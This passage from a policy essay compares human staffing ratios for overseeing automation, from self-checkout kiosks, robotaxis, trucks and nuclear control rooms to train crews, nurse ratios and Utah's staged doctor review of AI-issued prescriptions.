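A ratio of one to three could have this effect in a hypothetical store where a cashier serves 30 customers an hour, a kiosk serves 15, and each kiosk costs $3 an hour to own and maintain. With one supervisor for six kiosks, the store pays 48 cents per customer for labor and machines. With one for three, it pays 76 cents, compared with 83 cents for a customer who goes to a cashier. The kiosks then save less than 8 cents per customer, and losses from missed scans could erase that saving. A University of Leicester study of 39 retailers found that customers failed to scan an item in 1 to 4.8 percent of self-checkout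 transactions, at an average cost of €2.50 each time, which comes to between 2.5 and 12 euro cents per transaction. A store that has to keep a cashier on duty anyway might reasonably decide that the kiosks aren't worth having.

Theft is also an odd reason to regulate, since the store bears most of the loss itself. In the earlier model, its liability share for missed scans is already close to 1. At the highest rate in the Leicester study, a kiosk with 15 customers an hour loses €1.80 (roughly $2) an hour to missed scans. Moving from six kiosks per supervisor to three costs the store another $4.17 per kiosk-hour, so the second supervisor would cost more than catching every missed scan would save. Preventing people from walking out without paying might make the second supervisor worthwhile, because each incident costs an average of €88, but these incidents are much rarer.

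The better safety argument concerns problems that the store may not pay for, such as threats to its employees and police time spent on thefts. More staff may reduce these problems by deterring thieves. Nate Rose of the California Grocers Association doubts it, and told LAist that most employers discourage their workers from intervening in a theft. A person can deter some thieves just by standing there, but none of the Long Beach evidence measures how many.

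### A year later

In August 2026, the city surveyed managers and company representatives from 13 affected stores. Long Beach Post's *Monday Morning Coffee* (2026) reports that ten had closed their self-checkout lanes completely and the other three had restricted them. Some retailers said the rules were a factor in whether they would open more stores in the city. Union representatives said that members had lighter workloads and that stores were safer and gave better service.

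These are opinions from people with a stake in the outcome. No published figures yet show what happened to theft, jobs or prices in the affected stores. The managers reported longer lines and fewer open lanes, which suggests the stores didn't hire enough cashiers to replace all the kiosks they turned off. Several also reported more staff and closer oversight around the checkouts. Grocers had warned of higher prices, and the hypothetical store's costs rise by up to 35 cents per customer, but the store could absorb some of that or save money by letting people wait.

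A fall in theft would be hard to interpret even if the city had the data. Shoplifting incidents at the US retailers surveyed by the National Retail Federation (2026) fell by 12.4 percent in 2025, and few of those stores were in Long Beach. California had also just increased its penalties for theft. A useful study would compare the affected stores with similar ones in neighboring cities, before and after September 2025, and separate the stores that added supervisors from those that closed their kiosks. Ten of the 13 stores have no machines running, so the ratio can't have improved the oversight of machines there.

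Retailers have other ways to reduce losses. In the Leicester study, which ECR Retail Loss commissioned, losses rose by an average of 22 percent in the first year after stores introduced self-checkout. But according to Convenience Store, total losses are no higher now than in 2018, which suggests that stores have learned to manage the machines. When prompted on screen to check or rescan an item, more than 80 percent of customers corrected the mistake. Screens that show customers video of themselves cut losses by 12 percent, and software that detects missed scans cut them by 9 percent. One retailer had 28 percent fewer walkouts after it installed exit gates. Long Beach would still require a store with all of these measures to have one supervisor for every three kiosks.

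### The same number in Rhode Island

Other California cities copied the ordinance before Long Beach had any results. Costa Mesa's council passed its version by five votes to two in February 2026, according to the city's *Summary of Adopted Ordinance No. 2026-02* (2026). Kiosks there must stand where employees and police can see them, according to CalChamber's *Costa Mesa Adopts Self-Checkout Staffing Ordinance* (2026). The city's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* (2026) says that a store has 15 days to fix a problem before anyone can sue, and that the council plans to review the law's effects in 2027. Santa Ana's rule took effect in June 2026. The city's *Ordinance No. NS-3095* gives public safety and theft as its reasons, but the president of UFCW Local 324 told supporters that stores were adding kiosks "not to improve service, but to cut jobs," according to the union's *Workers and Community Testify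 in Support of Santa Ana Self-Checkout Regulation Ordinance* (2026).

The first statewide law, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026), passed in June 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also uses a ratio of one to three, but it requires a grocery store to have one staffed checkout lane, not one supervisor, for every three kiosks. An employee who monitors kiosks can't do anything else at the same time, but the law doesn't limit how many kiosks that person monitors.

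The difference greatly affects how much oversight each kiosk can get. A store with 12 kiosks needs four supervisors and one cashier in Long Beach, but four cashiers and as few as one supervisor in Rhode Island. Both stores employ five people, but each kiosk can get 20 minutes of attention an hour in Long Beach and only five in Rhode Island. Representative Megan Cotter, one of the Rhode Island bill's sponsors, called it "a jobs issue" in Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026), though the sponsors also wanted to help older customers who struggle with the machines.

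Rhode Island's penalties are weaker too. A first violation brings only a warning, and later ones cost a store four hours of a clerk's wages per day, up to $500. At $25 an hour, a store that is one cashier short for the 12 hours a day that the ratio applies would save $300 in wages and pay a fine of about $100. The stronger deterrent is that a store that still hasn't complied 30 days after receiving notice is violating the state's law on deceptive trade practices.

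More places may follow. *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026) lists bills in Massachusetts, Ohio, New York City and elsewhere. San Francisco is considering requiring one human cashier for every three kiosks, according to *SF supe proposes ordinance* (Hughes, 2026). In California, a 2024 bill that would have required one employee for every two kiosks failed, and its successor drops the ratio and would require only a staffed lane.

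### Remote staff for driverless cars

China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that allow fully automated taxis to operate without staff on board in areas the city has approved, if the company has at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Automated buses still need a driver or safety officer on board, and trucks generally do too.

The same ratio affects taxis much less than kiosks. A driverless taxi replaces a whole driver, so at $25 an hour the company pays $8.33 for supervision and still saves $16.67. A kiosk in the earlier example replaces half a cashier, worth $12.50 an hour, and costs $11.33 an hour, including its share of a supervisor's wage. Whether a ratio slows or stops automation therefore depends on how much labor each machine replaces.

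Operators have disclosed much looser ratios. In February 2026, Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, told Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, though not every car is on the road at once. Pony.ai, which runs robotaxis in several Chinese cities, told investors in 2025 that one remote assistant handled about 20 cars and that it aimed for 30. Either Chinese cities don't apply the national guideline strictly, or Pony.ai counts its assistants separately from safety officers.

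These workers also do different jobs. A safety officer under the Chinese guidelines supervises the cars and must be ready to step in. Waymo's agents mostly answer requests for guidance from a car's software, for instance on whether it may pass a blocked lane, and the software still does the driving. An agent who waits for requests can serve many more cars than someone who watches them continuously, but won't notice a dangerous car if its software fails to detect the problem. Comparing one to three with one to 43 therefore doesn't show which system is safer.

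For agents who answer questions, the right ratio of cars to agents also depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose each car needs one minute of help an hour, at random times. At a company with 40 cars and one agent, the agent would be busy for 40 minutes an hour, so about two thirds of requests would arrive while the agent was helping another car. At a company with 3,000 cars and 70 agents, 50 agents would be busy on average, and fewer than one request in 100 would have to wait. The larger company has more cars per agent but gives much faster help, because its agents share the work. The same legal ratio would therefore be too loose for the small company or too strict for the large one.

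This calculation assumes that cars get into trouble independently, but sometimes one event affects many cars at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation before crossing, and the requests arrived faster than the agents could answer them. Some cars sat in the road and added to the traffic. If a similar event tripled the need for help in the example, the 3,000 cars would need 150 agents, but the company would have only 70.

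A generous ratio, such as one to three, would give the company 1,000 agents, who could easily handle the surge on such days. But the other 930 would cost about $204 million a year at $25 an hour and would have almost nothing to do on a normal day. The company could handle the same surge more cheaply with 80 extra people on call, or with software that doesn't need an agent's help at every dark traffic light. A regulator could require the company to show that it can answer requests quickly in a citywide power cut, and let it decide how many agents to employ.

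### A person in every truck

The strictest ratio is the one in the US truck bills, which is one operator per truck. California's AB 316, which the Teamsters union backed, would have required a trained safety operator in every automated truck weighing more than 10,000 pounds. After about five years, the state Department of Motor Vehicles would have reported on the trucks' safety and on trucking jobs, and lawmakers would have held a hearing before any truck could run without an operator. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2023, saying that existing law gave regulators enough authority, and vetoed a similar one in 2024.

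If the rule requires one worker per truck, the company saves none of the driver's wage. It might still automate if the software drove more safely or used less fuel, but it would have little reason to do so to cut labor costs. Removing that incentive is the rule's purpose for supporters who want to keep truckers employed.

The safety argument is strongest while the technology is new. A trained, attentive operator can take over when the software makes a mistake, which is why developers use such people in testing. As the software improves, the operator has less to do and becomes more likely to stop watching, as Uber's safety driver did in Tempe. The rule still costs the same, but the operator contributes less unless the employer keeps them alert.

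A person on board an automated truck can't always take over the driving. In May 2025, the company Aurora began hauling freight in Texas with nobody in the driver's seat. A few weeks later it put someone back at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, which was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora said this person was an observer and wouldn't operate the truck. A law that required only a person on board would accept the observer, while AB 316 required someone trained to intervene. That makes AB 316 a better safety rule, though employers would pay about the same in wages under either.

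### Fewer operators per reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has allowed a much lower ratio of operators to reactors after tests of what operators can handle. Its standard rule requires at least four licensed operators on shift at a plant with one running reactor. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors, all run from one control room. At that ratio the plant would have needed 48 operators, and the NRC's staffing table didn't cover more than two reactors in one control room.

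NuScale proposed six operators and had to show that six were enough. It built a simulator of the control room and gave trained crews scenarios designed to overload them with trouble at several reactors at once. Evaluators assessed whether the crews completed the necessary tasks in time, how well they understood the state of the plant, and how heavy they found the workload. NRC staff reviewed the methods and results. The NRC accepted six operators when it certified the design in January 2023. By then NuScale had run more tests with smaller crews, and in 2021 the NRC had separately approved a plan with three.

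Most of the reduction comes from the reactors' design. According to NuScale, the reactors can shut down and cool themselves without electricity, added water or operator action. An operator who misses an alarm therefore has more time to recover, and a mistake is less likely to harm anyone. The approval applies only to this design and control room, so the owner of an older plant couldn't use it to cut its crew.

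The drop also looks larger than it is because the reactors are small. Each produces about 50 megawatts of electricity in the certified design, so 12 produce about 600. A crew of three has one operator for every 200 megawatts, compared with one for every 250 at a conventional 1,000-megawatt reactor with four operators. NuScale's smallest crew is therefore slightly larger than a conventional one per unit of electricity.

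The simulator tests involved only a few crews, who knew they were being tested, and a test lasting hours can't show how alert people remain after years of uneventful shifts. NuScale also stood to save money if the crews passed, which is why the NRC's review matters. No NuScale plant is running yet, so nobody knows how three operators would perform with real reactors. Still, the NRC had far better evidence for choosing three operators than Long Beach had for choosing three kiosks.

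### When the technology changes

A bargained staffing ratio stays the same until somebody has enough political power to reopen it. If self-checkout kiosks become so reliable that one employee could easily watch ten, Long Beach stores will still need one employee for every three. The rule will protect jobs but add little to safety. The union has no reason to ask for a looser ratio, and the stores may already have removed the kiosks.

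A fixed ratio can also become too loose. Suppose new software fixes the simple problems and leaves supervisors to handle theft and angry customers. Each kiosk might need help half as often, but each case could take four times as long. A supervisor with three kiosks would then have twice as much work, even though the store was still obeying the law.

A staffing ratio based on measured workload can change with the technology, but it gives workers no lasting protection. NuScale halved its proposed crew within a few years, before it had built a plant. A bargained ratio is therefore better for keeping people employed, while a tested one is usually better for oversight. The test has to cover bad days as well as ordinary ones, or it will produce a ratio like 70 agents for 3,000 cars, which is enough only until there is a power outage.

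Testing also tends to reduce staffing, because a company will pay for a study when it expects to need fewer people but has no reason to pay for one that might show it needs more. A regulator can correct this by requiring new tests after any major change to the machine and restoring the old staffing level if the crew fails them. The NRC has the money and expertise to do this, but most city governments don't.

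Testing self-checkout supervisors would be much cheaper than simulating a nuclear plant. A city could send test shoppers through the kiosks with unscanned items and compare how many of those items a supervisor catches when watching three kiosks and when watching six. It could then keep one supervisor per three kiosks as the default and allow one per six in stores where supervisors catch just as many. A store with six kiosks open 12 hours a day would save about $110,000 a year by using one supervisor instead of two, so it could pay for the test.

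Ratios are harder to apply to AI agents because it isn't clear what counts as one machine. Kiosks, trucks and reactors are easy to count, but an agent may hand parts of its job to 50 copies of itself and shut them down a minute later. A rule of one person per ten agents would require six people if the law counted all 51, and one if it counted only the first. A firm could also reduce the number of supervisors it needs by replacing ten small agents with one that does ten times as much work. A limit on actions per supervisor would be harder to avoid, but the law would have to define an action, and some actions need far more checking than others.

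## What crew-size and nurse-ratio laws did for safety and jobs

Nobody has years of data yet on how many people it takes to supervise AI agents, but governments have set minimum crews for trains since the early 1900s. They have also set minimum cockpit crews for airliners and limits on patients per nurse. The extra person does very different work in each case. A fireman on a diesel locomotive had no fire to tend, while a second pilot checks what the first is doing, and a nurse with fewer patients can do more for each one.

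### Full crews and firemen without fires

Arkansas passed one of the best-known state "full-crew" laws in 1907. It required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen on most freight trains of more than 25 cars. Supporters called it a safety law, and brakemen then had plenty to do, such as throwing switches and walking back with a flag to warn the next train if theirs stopped. Railroads kept challenging the law as brakes and signals improved. A federal trial court eventually agreed that the extra workers no longer made trains much safer, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1968 because the evidence conflicted and the justices thought the legislature should weigh it.

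A 1937 agreement between railroads and unions protected firemen's jobs for decades after their original work disappeared. Firemen had shoveled coal and tended the boiler on steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives have no boiler fire, but the agreement kept firemen on most of them. The unions argued that a fireman kept a lookout on the engineer's blind side and could take over if the engineer collapsed. A presidential commission concluded in 1962 that freight and yard diesels didn't need firemen, and in 1963 an arbitration board let railroads eliminate about 90 percent of those posts. Firemen with more than ten years' service kept their jobs, while most of those with less than two years lost them. The dispute continued until 1972, when the two sides agreed to phase out the remaining posts as firemen retired or moved on.

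Train crews shrank from around five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Train accidents per mile fell by more than half between 1980 and 2000. Deregulation in 1980 had given railroads more money to repair their tracks, so the drop doesn't show that small crews are safer, but it suggests that any harm from smaller crews was small compared with the benefit of better track and equipment.

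### The two-person rule of 2024

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) stopped the decline in train crew sizes by setting a default minimum of two people. Smaller railroads that notify the agency and take certain precautions can keep one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect, or start new ones that don't carry the most hazardous materials. The largest railroads need the agency's approval for one-person operations, and must show that one person would be at least as safe as two. Those that get approval must report safety data every year.

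The agency admitted that it didn't have enough data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits. It described only one type of accident as more likely with a one-person crew, in which the engineer becomes unresponsive on a locomotive that has no device to stop the train. It said such an accident might not have happened yet. An alerter, which sounds an alarm and then brakes if the engineer stops touching the controls, addresses the same danger without the wage of a second crew member. The rule requires alerters on many one-person trains.

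The agency also pointed to a rise in accidents caused by human factors, from 0.95 per million train-miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. This is weak support for the rule because the largest railroads already ran all their main-line trains with at least two people, so many of these accidents probably happened with a second crewmember on board. Judge Elizabeth Branch, dissenting from the 2026 ruling, objected that the agency never connected the accidents to crew size.

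The better argument is about what a conductor does. The engineer drives, while the conductor manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. The Federal Railroad Administration explained that one person can't both secure a train with hand brakes and follow the agency's rules for checking that the brakes hold. Automatic systems now prevent many collisions and derailments, but the agency identified eight safety functions that conductors perform and these systems don't. Witnesses described conductors who separated cars to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing. One former engineer said a conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive to warn a child on the track after the horn and bell had failed.

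Stories like these show that a second person can help, but not how often. In the worst recent disaster on a one-person train, a parked oil train rolled into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013 and exploded, killing 47 people. Its only crewmember had set too few hand brakes, but Canadian investigators couldn't determine whether a second person would have prevented the accident.

Railroads replied that nobody had shown one-person crews to be less safe. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, the Federal Railroad Administration had agreed and withdrawn an earlier proposal. Its administrator cited a study by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman that found no concrete evidence in favor of two-person crews, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. The railroads' trade association had commissioned that study. The agency also tried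 to override state crew laws, but a federal appeals court struck down that decision in 2021, partly because the lack of data didn't justify a national policy of one-person crews either.

The data are missing largely because accidents are rare. Suppose a railroad runs one-person trains for a million miles a year, and their true rate of human-factor accidents is 50 percent above the 2022 average. The railroad would expect about two accidents a year instead of one or two. It would need roughly 27 years of records to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A regulator that waits for proof of added danger may wait decades, and so may a railroad that has to prove its one-person trains are safe.

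The cost of the crew-size rule depends on what railroads would have done without it. The FRA estimated $6.6 million over ten years, nearly all of it for paperwork. It counted no extra wages for the largest railroads because they already use two-person crews. Vantuono's *FRA Crew Size Rule* attributes those crews to labor agreements. The railroads argued that the largest cost was the savings they would lose by not switching to one-person crews.

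Those savings could be large. If a conductor costs $60 an hour and a train averages 25 miles an hour, the second person costs $2.4 million per million train-miles. Suppose that person prevents 1.34 accidents over that distance, so that removing conductors would double the rate of human-factor accidents. The savings would then cover the conductor's cost only if the average accident cost at least about $1.8 million. Most train accidents do far less damage than that, but one disaster like Lac-Mégantic would raise the average substantially.

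On August 11, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule 2–1. The court found that the agency had acted reasonably, but did not decide whether two-person crews are safer than one-person crews. It quoted an earlier opinion: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* still calls the evidence insubstantial, and the two railroad associations said after the ruling that they were considering their options. The engineers' union, BLET, thanked the Trump administration for defending a rule that the Biden administration had written.

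Unions also want Congress to write the requirement into statute, which would be harder for a later administration to withdraw. In May 2026, a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add a rail safety measure requiring two-person crews to a large transportation bill. President Trump backed the measure while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). The railroads' association told Progressive Railroading that it would raise costs without proven safety benefits. A Senate committee chair leaned against attaching the measure to a short-term extension of the existing transportation law, according to Ogozalek and Marquette's *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language to any highway* (2026). Congress then passed an extension to December 11, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR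 and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026), which delayed the decision on the larger bill.

### From three people in the cockpit to two

A US rule from the 1940s required a flight engineer on airliners above 80,000 pounds, regardless of cockpit design. In 1965, regulators began basing each plane's required crew on workload, and they approved the DC-9 and Boeing 737 for two pilots. Under union agreements, some airlines still carried a third pilot in the 737, although it had no engineer's panel.

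By 1981, manufacturers were planning bigger two-pilot jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767, and the main US pilots' union was threatening to stop work over them. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force, and the union agreed to accept its findings. After examining accident records and cockpit workload, the task force concluded in July that safety didn't justify a third crew member. The new planes monitored their own engines and warned the pilots of faults, which had been much of the flight engineer's job.

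Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on an airline flight fell from 1 in 750,000 boardings in 1978–87 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, collision warnings and training account for much of that improvement, and nobody ran a trial comparing two- and three-person crews on similar planes. But an 18-fold improvement after airlines removed the flight engineer's post would be very hard to explain if the third person had been essential. Flight engineers' jobs disappeared as airlines retired the older planes, though many US flight engineers were qualified pilots and could work as pilots instead.

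### Why the second pilot stays

Manufacturers and airlines have since considered reducing the cockpit crew from two pilots to one. In "extended minimum crew operations," one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other rested, probably outside the cockpit. A long flight could then carry fewer pilots. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects that this would stretch the limits on flying hours and sees it as a step toward flights with only one pilot on board.

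The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, on whether such flights could be at least as safe as flights with a normal crew. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the conclusion, published in June 2025, that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated." A disclaimer in EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* attributes the report's opinions to the outside researchers, but the agency did pause its work on new rules.

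AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers worried about a lone pilot falling ill, getting tired or dozing off, and about the loss of cross-checking. A resting colleague could come back in an emergency, but people think slowly for some time after waking. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that before EASA reconsiders, it wants cockpits that can manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and supply automatic backups. The jets of 1981 met much the same condition, since their equipment had already taken over most of the work of the crew member being removed.

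The study is a judgment about risk, because no airline has flown large jets this way long enough to produce accident rates. Some direct evidence on cross-checking comes from Key Dismukes and Ben Berman, who study human error in aviation. They observed 60 airline flights and recorded 899 deviations from correct procedure, of which the crews caught only about 18 percent. Most of the deviations were minor, and catching even a small share of the serious ones could be worth a pilot's salary. But these crews were trained professionals who had procedures for when to check each other, so their low catch rate should lower expectations of what an ordinary reviewer will catch.

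### California's nurse ratios

In 2004, California became the first US state to enforce nurse-to-patient ratios throughout its general hospitals. A nurse on a medical or surgical ward could have at most six patients, and from 2005 at most five. The limit in intensive care is two. Nurses' unions had campaigned for the law after hospitals cut costs in the 1990s. They argued that overworked nurses missed signs that patients were getting worse.

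In the best-known study supporting California's nurse-ratio law, Linda Aiken and colleagues surveyed 22,336 hospital nurses in California, Pennsylvania and New Jersey in 2006 and linked their answers to patient records. Nurses on California's medical and surgical wards each had about two fewer patients than those in the other two states. The researchers estimated that matching California's staffing would have reduced surgical deaths by 10.6 percent in Pennsylvania and 13.9 percent in New Jersey.

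These figures come from a statistical model, since neither state had changed its staffing. The survey also covers a single period. A hospital that can afford more nurses may also have better surgeons and equipment, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they measured.

Andrew Cook, Martin Gaynor, Melvin Stephens and Lowell Taylor (2012) avoided much of this problem by following California hospitals over time. Some had to hire nurses to comply with the law, while others already had enough. If the ratios saved lives, the first group should have improved more. Its staffing rose, but its rates of pressure sores and deaths from treatable complications did not improve relative to the second group's.

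This design gives better evidence about the law itself, though it could have missed a modest benefit or one in other outcomes. Barbara Mark and colleagues compared California with other states before and after the law and found mixed results. Deaths from treatable complications fell more in some California hospitals, but infections from medical care also rose more in some.

The law also did less for jobs than its supporters might have expected. Elizabeth Munnich found that wards had more nurses per patient, but she found no measurable change in the total number of nurses in California hospitals or the hours they worked. She suggests that hospital closures and the reclassification of existing staff offset the new hiring. Nurses may still have gained in pay and safety. Mark and colleagues found that nurses' pay grew up to 12 percent more in California cities than elsewhere, although Munnich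 found at most a modest effect. Paul Leigh and colleagues estimated that the law reduced nurses' injuries and illnesses at work by almost a third.

### The Queensland study

The strongest evidence for nurse ratios comes from Queensland, Australia. In July 2016, the state required 27 public hospitals to average no more than four patients per nurse on medical and surgical wards during the day and seven at night. In a 2021 study in *The Lancet*, Matthew McHugh, Aiken and colleagues compared these hospitals with 28 others in the state, using records of about 232,000 patients before the change and 257,000 two years after it.

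The odds that a patient would die within 30 days fell by 11 percent in the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7 percent in the comparison hospitals, though that rise could be due to chance. Readmissions rose only in the comparison hospitals. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent lower odds of death, a pattern that wouldn't appear if the rule had merely started in a good year.

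Queensland didn't choose the 27 hospitals at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The researchers estimated that the ratios prevented 145 deaths and required 167 additional nurses, at a cost of about A$33 million. They estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice that cost. A hospital saves that money only if it closes the beds that are freed up, though it can also use them to treat more people. Even without the savings, the cost is about A$230,000 per death prevented, which is low by the usual standards of health spending.

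Queensland's ratios were averages for a ward, so a manager could put nurses where patients needed them most, for example by giving one nurse three very sick patients and another nurse five who were recovering. California's limits apply to each nurse at all times, including meal breaks. Nobody has tested whether this difference in the rules explains the difference in results.

### The nursing-home rule that never took effect

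In May 2024, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) set the first national minimum for total nursing hours in nursing homes. A home would have needed 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 hours from a registered nurse and 2.45 from an aide. For 100 residents, those hours come to about 43 eight-hour shifts a day, seven of them worked by registered nurses. The home would also have needed a registered nurse on site at all times.

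CMS estimated that its nursing home staffing rule would cost $43 billion over ten years. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that it would save about 13,000 lives a year. Nursing homes said they couldn't find or pay enough nurses, especially in rural areas. A study CMS had commissioned found better care at higher staffing levels but no single level that guaranteed good care.

Federal judges in Texas and Iowa struck down the main requirements in 2025, ruling that CMS had exceeded the authority Congress gave it. Congress then blocked enforcement until late 2034, and in December 2025 CMS repealed the standards. Homes must still meet an older, much weaker requirement to have a registered nurse on duty eight hours a day. Because homes never had to comply with the new rule, it provides no evidence about safety or jobs.

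Min Chen and David Grabowski found that minimum staffing standards for nursing homes in California and Ohio raised nursing hours per resident by about 5 percent. Homes received fewer citations for severe problems, and some health outcomes improved. But an hour from an aide counted the same as an hour from a nurse, so homes relied more on aides, who cost less. They also cut support staff, who didn't count toward the standards. Jordan Matsudaira studied California's standard separately and found more aide hours but no clear improvement in quality.

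### What the extra person contributes

The table compares the main cases. Most of these jobs combine several kinds of work, so the second column lists the main one.

| Required person | Main work | Evidence on safety | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireman on a diesel freight train | Standing by and keeping a lookout | No controlled study, and accident rates later fell | Kept posts for decades |
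| Second crewmember on a train | Sharing work and responding to emergencies | No reliable measurement | Protects existing posts |
| Third person in a newer cockpit | Standing by | Flying became much safer without one | Post disappeared |
| Second airline pilot | Independent checking, sharing work and backup | Study couldn't show that one pilot would be as safe | Post remains |
| Additional hospital nurse | Sharing work | Fewer deaths in Queensland, mixed results in California | Little change in California's total |
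| Additional nursing-home staff | Sharing work | Some gains under state rules | More aides, fewer support staff |

The measured gains all come from sharing work. A ward nurse with too many patients leaves some care undone, so adding another nurse helps on an ordinary day. Hospitals also treat enough seriously ill patients for researchers to detect a modest fall in deaths. A second train crewmember may be just as valuable on the one day in ten years when a train catches fire, but that benefit hardly ever appears in the data, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the second person does nothing.

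Reviewers with far too many files of AI output to check are somewhat like overworked nurses, and the nurse studies give some reason to think that a lower caseload would help reviewers too. But an additional nurse usually improves care by doing necessary tasks, such as giving medicine on time, while an additional reviewer helps only by finding mistakes. If the AI is nearly always right, the reviewer's job is closer to the fireman's.

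The second pilot is a better model for independent checking, but employers would have to copy the working conditions as well as the headcount. Airline pilots take turns flying, so both keep their skills, and each can read the instruments without relying on the other. They also have a strong personal interest in catching mistakes, because both are on the plane. A claims reviewer who sees only the software's summary has none of these advantages. An AI agent may also take hundreds of steps in the time a pilot needs to question one altitude setting.

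Unlike railroads, employers who use AI can measure checking without waiting for accidents, by planting errors. A firm could randomly assign reviewers to heavy or light caseloads and plant 500 errors in each group's work. If one group caught 80 percent and the other 70 percent, the difference would be far too large to attribute to chance, and the firm might have its answer within weeks. The test would reveal much less about whether reviewers would catch a disastrous error of a kind nobody had thought to plant.

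## Licenses for AI systems that do professional work

People use "licensing AI" to mean three things. A government can test an AI, rather than the people who check its work, before permitting it to do work that the law reserves for qualified people, such as prescribing medicine. It can require the AI to work under a licensed person who is responsible for the results. It can also require a company to get approval before releasing a powerful new model. This last requirement would affect every use of the model, professional or not.

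In Utah's pilots, the AI has the state's permission to operate, and each prescription carries a licensed doctor's name. The state can waive its rules for one company's product for up to 12 months and extend the waiver twice. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the waiver isn't a license, and the state can end it at any time for any reason. But Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Utah had given "something that is not human a medical license."

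### Utah's prescription pilots

The first pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot began with 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. The software also checks a pharmacy database. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

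The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) would loosen supervision in stages. Doctors would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy, renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they did, and then 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. But 250 patients is barely more than one per drug, so some drugs might have moved to the second stage before a doctor had checked any renewals for them. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs needs 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second stage.

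In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that doctors were still approving every renewal in early November, a year after the agreement took effect.

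Nolla Health's acne pilot, announced in October 2026, goes further because the AI can start a treatment. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face, and the software chooses among approved creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must independently approve every prescription, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews all of them afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor checks 10 percent of prescriptions each month. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the last stage as a weekly sample, but the state's own account is monthly.)

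To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If a severe adverse event occurs, it must report the event within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review everything.

### What staged review can detect

If a share *p* of prescriptions is wrong and doctors examine *n* of them, the chance that they see at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the two pilots, assuming one prescription per patient.

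| Stage | Cases reviewed | Chance of seeing an error if 1% are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong | Doctor checks before the patient gets the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first 100 patients | 100 | 63% | 10% | Yes |
| Nolla, next 400 patients | 400 | 98% | 33% | No |
| Nolla, monthly sample of 1,000 prescriptions | 100 | 63% | 10% | No |
| Doctronic, first 250 in a drug group | 250 | 92% | 22% | Yes |
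| Doctronic, next 1,000 patients | 1,000 | Over 99% | 63% | No |

Nolla's first stage would therefore miss a 1 percent error rate more than a third of the time. Even if all 100 prescriptions were right, the state could only be fairly confident that the true error rate was below about 3 percent. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 1,000 prescriptions a month, one patient a month would get a wrong prescription, and it would take more than ten months, on average, for the monthly sample to include such an error.

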